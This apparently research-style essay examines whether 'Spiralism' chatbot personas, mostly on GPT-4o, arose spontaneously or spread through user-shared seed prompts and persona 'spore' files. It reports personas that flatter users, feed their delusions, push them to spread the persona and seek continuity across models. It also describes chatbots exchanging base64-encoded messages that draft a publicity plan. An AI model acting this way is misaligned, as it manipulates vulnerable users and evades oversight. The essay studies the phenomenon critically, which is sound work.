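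Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence that the themes can emerge without seeds. When copies of the model talked to each other, they tended to drift towards spirituality and consciousness, a pattern Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. One message that CivAI quotes has rows of spiral emojis around the words "All gratitude in one spiral". Kyle Fish of Anthropic said that generic prompts could lead to this state. A reader of Lopez's post commented that Claude's training data was probably too old to include the April 2025 posts.

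It is less clear that Claude's pattern is the same behaviour. In September 2025, Lopez believed it was the same phenomenon, but in March 2026 she called it "something comparable", which fits the evidence better. The copies had no human user to recruit, and they reinforced each other's habits, whereas a person can change the subject. The tests therefore support convergence on the theme, much as mystical language appeared in AI-written texts that researchers had not selected for spreading. They do not show the emergence of a persona that founds forums and distributes seeds.

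Spirals are weak evidence of copying. Pollak points out that they are among humanity's oldest symbols, with carvings in nearly every culture, and that people associate them with both growth and hypnotic control. A model could therefore start using spirals for many different reasons. The word "Flamebearer" is more arbitrary, so if two users' chatbots both used it, a shared source would be more likely.

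The origin of the "Ache" is harder to judge. Lopez saw the word so often that she wanted to know whether models produced it independently or users had spread it. A reader who had collected models' writing about self-awareness for years had never seen them use it this way. Another reader noted that models asked for their best possible sentence kept writing about abandoned lighthouses, so a model can repeat an image without users spreading it. Counting the word in hundreds of clean sessions with the spring 2025 version of GPT-4o would have helped settle the question, but ChatGPT no longer offers that model.

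### Seeds, spores and manifestos

There is direct evidence that people spread the behaviour deliberately. Users and their personas tested new seeds and posted them online. Lopez found only a few transcripts, but in those the user had often begun with a seed. When she tried some seeds, about half worked, even though she used ChatGPT 5, which people in these communities considered less responsive than GPT-4o.

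They also made "spores", files that define a persona so that it can continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Some were for private use, and others were public. Many of the manifestos had the stated purpose of getting Spiralism into the training data of future models.

Lopez decoded one exchange in which users had apparently passed messages between two chatbots in base64, a simple way of encoding text. In it, the chatbots wrote a publicity plan that called for three short posts a day on X, one daily comment on Reddit and two articles a week on Medium. New recruits were to begin by pasting a text into several AI systems and reporting what happened. Lopez does not show that anyone followed the plan.

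Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* describes people on Discord and Reddit sharing similar codes and symbols from their chatbots. In SPZH's *New “religion” centered on faith in AI emerging in the world*, CivAI's co-founder Lukas Hansen compares the spread of seeds and spores to chain mail. The comparison fits texts that ask readers to pass them on, but it doesn't show how many personas began with such a text.

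Some of Lopez's observations suggest that copying does not fully explain the personas. Many of the forums had about ten subscribers, and only the founder posted. Users seemed absorbed in their own AI and rarely wrote about anybody else's. Some were upset to find what they believed were their own insights in other people's posts, and suspected theft. People who had knowingly copied those ideas would have little reason to suspect this. A simpler explanation is that the same model had given similar "insights" to many users.

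But a subscriber count does not measure how many people read a forum, and users can pick up an idea without copying any text. One reader of Lopez's post described a months-long episode that began in April 2025 and included sleeplessness and grandiose beliefs. The reader had already heard about people causing AIs to develop personas and had wanted to study the phenomenon. Even if this reader never pasted a seed, the idea came from other users, so the case does not count as spontaneous emergence.

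The investigation also led to at least one new incident. Another reader wrote a new seed based on the examples in Lopez's article and reported that it worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Often seeded or usually spontaneous?

In 2025, Lopez wrote that users in the few available transcripts had often started with a seed. In March 2026, she wrote that the behaviour "usually" seemed to appear spontaneously. These statements may not conflict, because the first describes conversations she could read, while the second seems to describe all the accounts she followed, most of them without transcripts.

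Both statements could be accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that eight of the 115 cases had transcripts and six of those began with a seed. The seeded share of all 115 could then be anywhere from 5%, if none of the other 107 was seeded, to 98%, if all of them were. So few transcripts cannot narrow that range, and neither can impressions from the other posts, which usually do not show how the conversation began.

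The two groups' reports are probably biased in opposite directions. Someone who wants to spread a seed has good reason to publish a transcript showing that it works, which would make seeds look more common than they were. Someone who believes a conscious being has chosen to speak to them has little reason to mention a prompt, which would make awakenings look spontaneous.

The two statements may also use different standards. In the second, Lopez may have counted a case as spontaneous if the user had read about awakened chatbots but never pasted a seed.

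Lopez supports her later view with her own test, reporting in CivAI's article that GPT-4o did not need seeds "or even all that much goading" to begin espousing Spiralism, with consistent themes and terms. This makes it more plausible that ordinary users encountered it unprompted. But goading is a form of prompting, and she does not publish the conversations or a success rate. Her test also concerns what GPT-4o could do, not how many of the reported cases began that way.

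### Two removals of GPT-4o

Lopez noticed that the phenomenon declined when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025. By March 2026, about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. She attributes much of the wave to GPT-4o, and its removal is a natural explanation for the decline.

The model's return within days weakens this explanation, although users suspected that the restored version was different, and GPT-5 had arrived in the meantime. People also lose interest in hobbies over time. If 10% of the remaining account holders had lost interest each month, 52% would have stopped after seven months, even if GPT-4o had never been removed. Lopez does not compare her accounts with a similar group, such as people who had taken up another online interest that spring.

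The return of GPT-4o could have been a second test. The reappearance of personas among users who had never encountered a seed would have been good evidence for emergence. Lopez did find new cases after 7 August, but she does not say how many involved GPT-4o or what those users had read.

The final retirement raises similar problems. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5. Posts about Spiralism then fell sharply, according to a report in The Verge summarised by TechRepublic. GPT-4o is the obvious candidate because most of the known cases started with it, but the timing alone cannot separate the effect of its removal from that of the other models. OpenAI also left its API unchanged at that time, so people with some technical skill could still use the older models.

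A fall in posts may exaggerate the fall in interest. GPT-4o had been writing many of the posts, so its removal would have reduced their number even if no user's beliefs had changed. An investigator would need to count the people still taking part as well as their posts.

Lopez's figures on accounts don't match the sharp fall in posts. By March 2026, about half of the accounts in her sample had stopped. In August, TechRepublic reported that about half were still active and devoted to the subject. If both figures are right, hardly any of the remaining accounts stopped in those five months. They may have posted less, or the fall in posts may have happened mostly among people outside her sample. The August article may also have repeated an old figure.

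The two removals support the view that GPT-4o mattered. But withdrawing a model stops both seeded and unprompted cases, so the decline, whatever its size, does not help separate the GPT-4o cases that arose independently from those that spread through shared prompts.

### Objections to the parasite account

Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it harms its user and leads the user to spread it. She compares such personas to biological parasites, which need no conscious plan to reproduce. She thinks most spiral personas fit this description, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs.

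One critic objected that Lopez had described the texts closely but left out what the users believed. The critic argued that people who think they are helping a sentient being in distress have an obvious reason to post its messages, and compared her approach to explaining Christianity as an unusual kind of text that infects its readers, without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. Lopez replied that something can be a parasite even if its host has good intentions. She thought that many users acted both from altruism and from a sense of self-importance that the chatbot had encouraged.

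The critic's point matters for explaining the growth because, if belief motivates people to post, posts can surge even when the chatbot never asks for publicity. Interviewers could test this by asking users when they first wanted to share their persona and whether the chatbot had already suggested it. Without users' accounts or full transcripts, anyone who accepts the parasite explanation may be attributing users' decisions to the chatbot.

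Another reader questioned the claim that most cases were harmful. Lopez conceded she might have overstated it, and she edited her post. But her 2026 article again says the majority seem harmful, without giving a count. Others asked for an anonymised table of dates, forums and features. She had withheld details partly to protect users, which justifies omitting names and quotations but not monthly totals.

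Raymond Douglas develops the parasite account in *Persona Parasitology*. He argues that a pattern of information is being copied and the persona is only a symptom of it, so a friendly persona could belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively. He suggests that an even better comparison may be prions, misfolded proteins that can arise spontaneously and then make other proteins misfold in the same way.

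Under the prion comparison, emergence and contagion could both be involved, with a model producing the first cases unprompted and users then spreading them. The comparison also leaves open how much of a persona's content comes from the seed. One of Lopez's readers suggested that each model might already have the potential to enter a "Spiral state", in which case the seed would only trigger it. An experiment could test this by comparing a seed about spirals with a seed about tides. If the tide seed reliably produced personas devoted to tides, the seed's content would be passing to the persona. If both seeds produced spiral personas, most of the content would be coming from the model.

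Douglas also made predictions that others could check in late 2026. He expected distinct variants to develop, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting. He expected useful behaviours such as seeking continuity to persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols drifted or disappeared. TechRepublic's August 2026 account still describes one broad pattern built around the spiral, which is slight evidence against his predictions. But a short news article could easily miss variants, and Douglas warned that a small population might not go through enough cycles of copying to produce them.

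### A verdict on origin, growth and persistence

The evidence supports different conclusions about how the behaviour began, why it grew and why it lasted. The grades below use the same words as the scale for individual cases:

| Question | Verdict | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the mystical themes arise without a seed? | Yes, documented in Anthropic's tests of Claude | Proof that the opening prompts suggested the themes |
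| Can a lasting persona that recruits its user arise without a seed? | Probably | A confirmed early transcript, with records of what the user had read |
| Why did cases surge in April 2025? | A change to GPT-4o probably contributed, and so did seeds; their shares cannot be assessed | Weekly counts by model version, with and without a seed |
| Why did some personas persist? | Probably because users preserved them and moved them to other models | Records of which model each user had and whether they loaded a saved persona |

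The second verdict falls short of "documented" because Lopez's articles contain no case with enough records to rule out earlier exposure. The strongest case would be a conversation from before April 2025, confirmed by an account export, in which GPT-4o named itself and asked for publicity without the user suggesting either. The export would have to include the user's custom instructions and any custom version of ChatGPT they were using.

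OpenAI could provide the most useful evidence about what caused the surge. It could count the conversations in which GPT-4o claimed to have awakened, week by week from January to May 2025, and work out how often the user had raised the idea first. If unprompted claims jumped in the days after 27 March, the update would become the leading explanation. Copying would become the leading explanation if those claims stayed level while conversations with seeds multiplied. A dated archive of the seeds would also help, since a widely shared seed from February would weaken the case for the update.

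A persona's persistence needs a different kind of record. A user who saves a persona from GPT-4o and reloads it in Claude is using a text to reproduce the behaviour, but no other person has influenced them. In a count of spiral posts, this would look the same as contagion between users. Researchers could start with Lopez's list of accounts and ask each user where their persona came from and how they kept it going.

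Stanford SPIRALS is collecting some of the missing conversations by inviting people who have had harmful experiences with chatbots to share their transcripts. It is likely to miss users who are happy with their personas, so it could not establish what share of the whole wave was seeded. The 19 sets of logs that Moore and colleagues analysed concern delusional conversations, which overlap with spiral personas but are not the same. Someone with access could still search them for known seeds and check whether each appeared before or after the chatbot first claimed to be awake.
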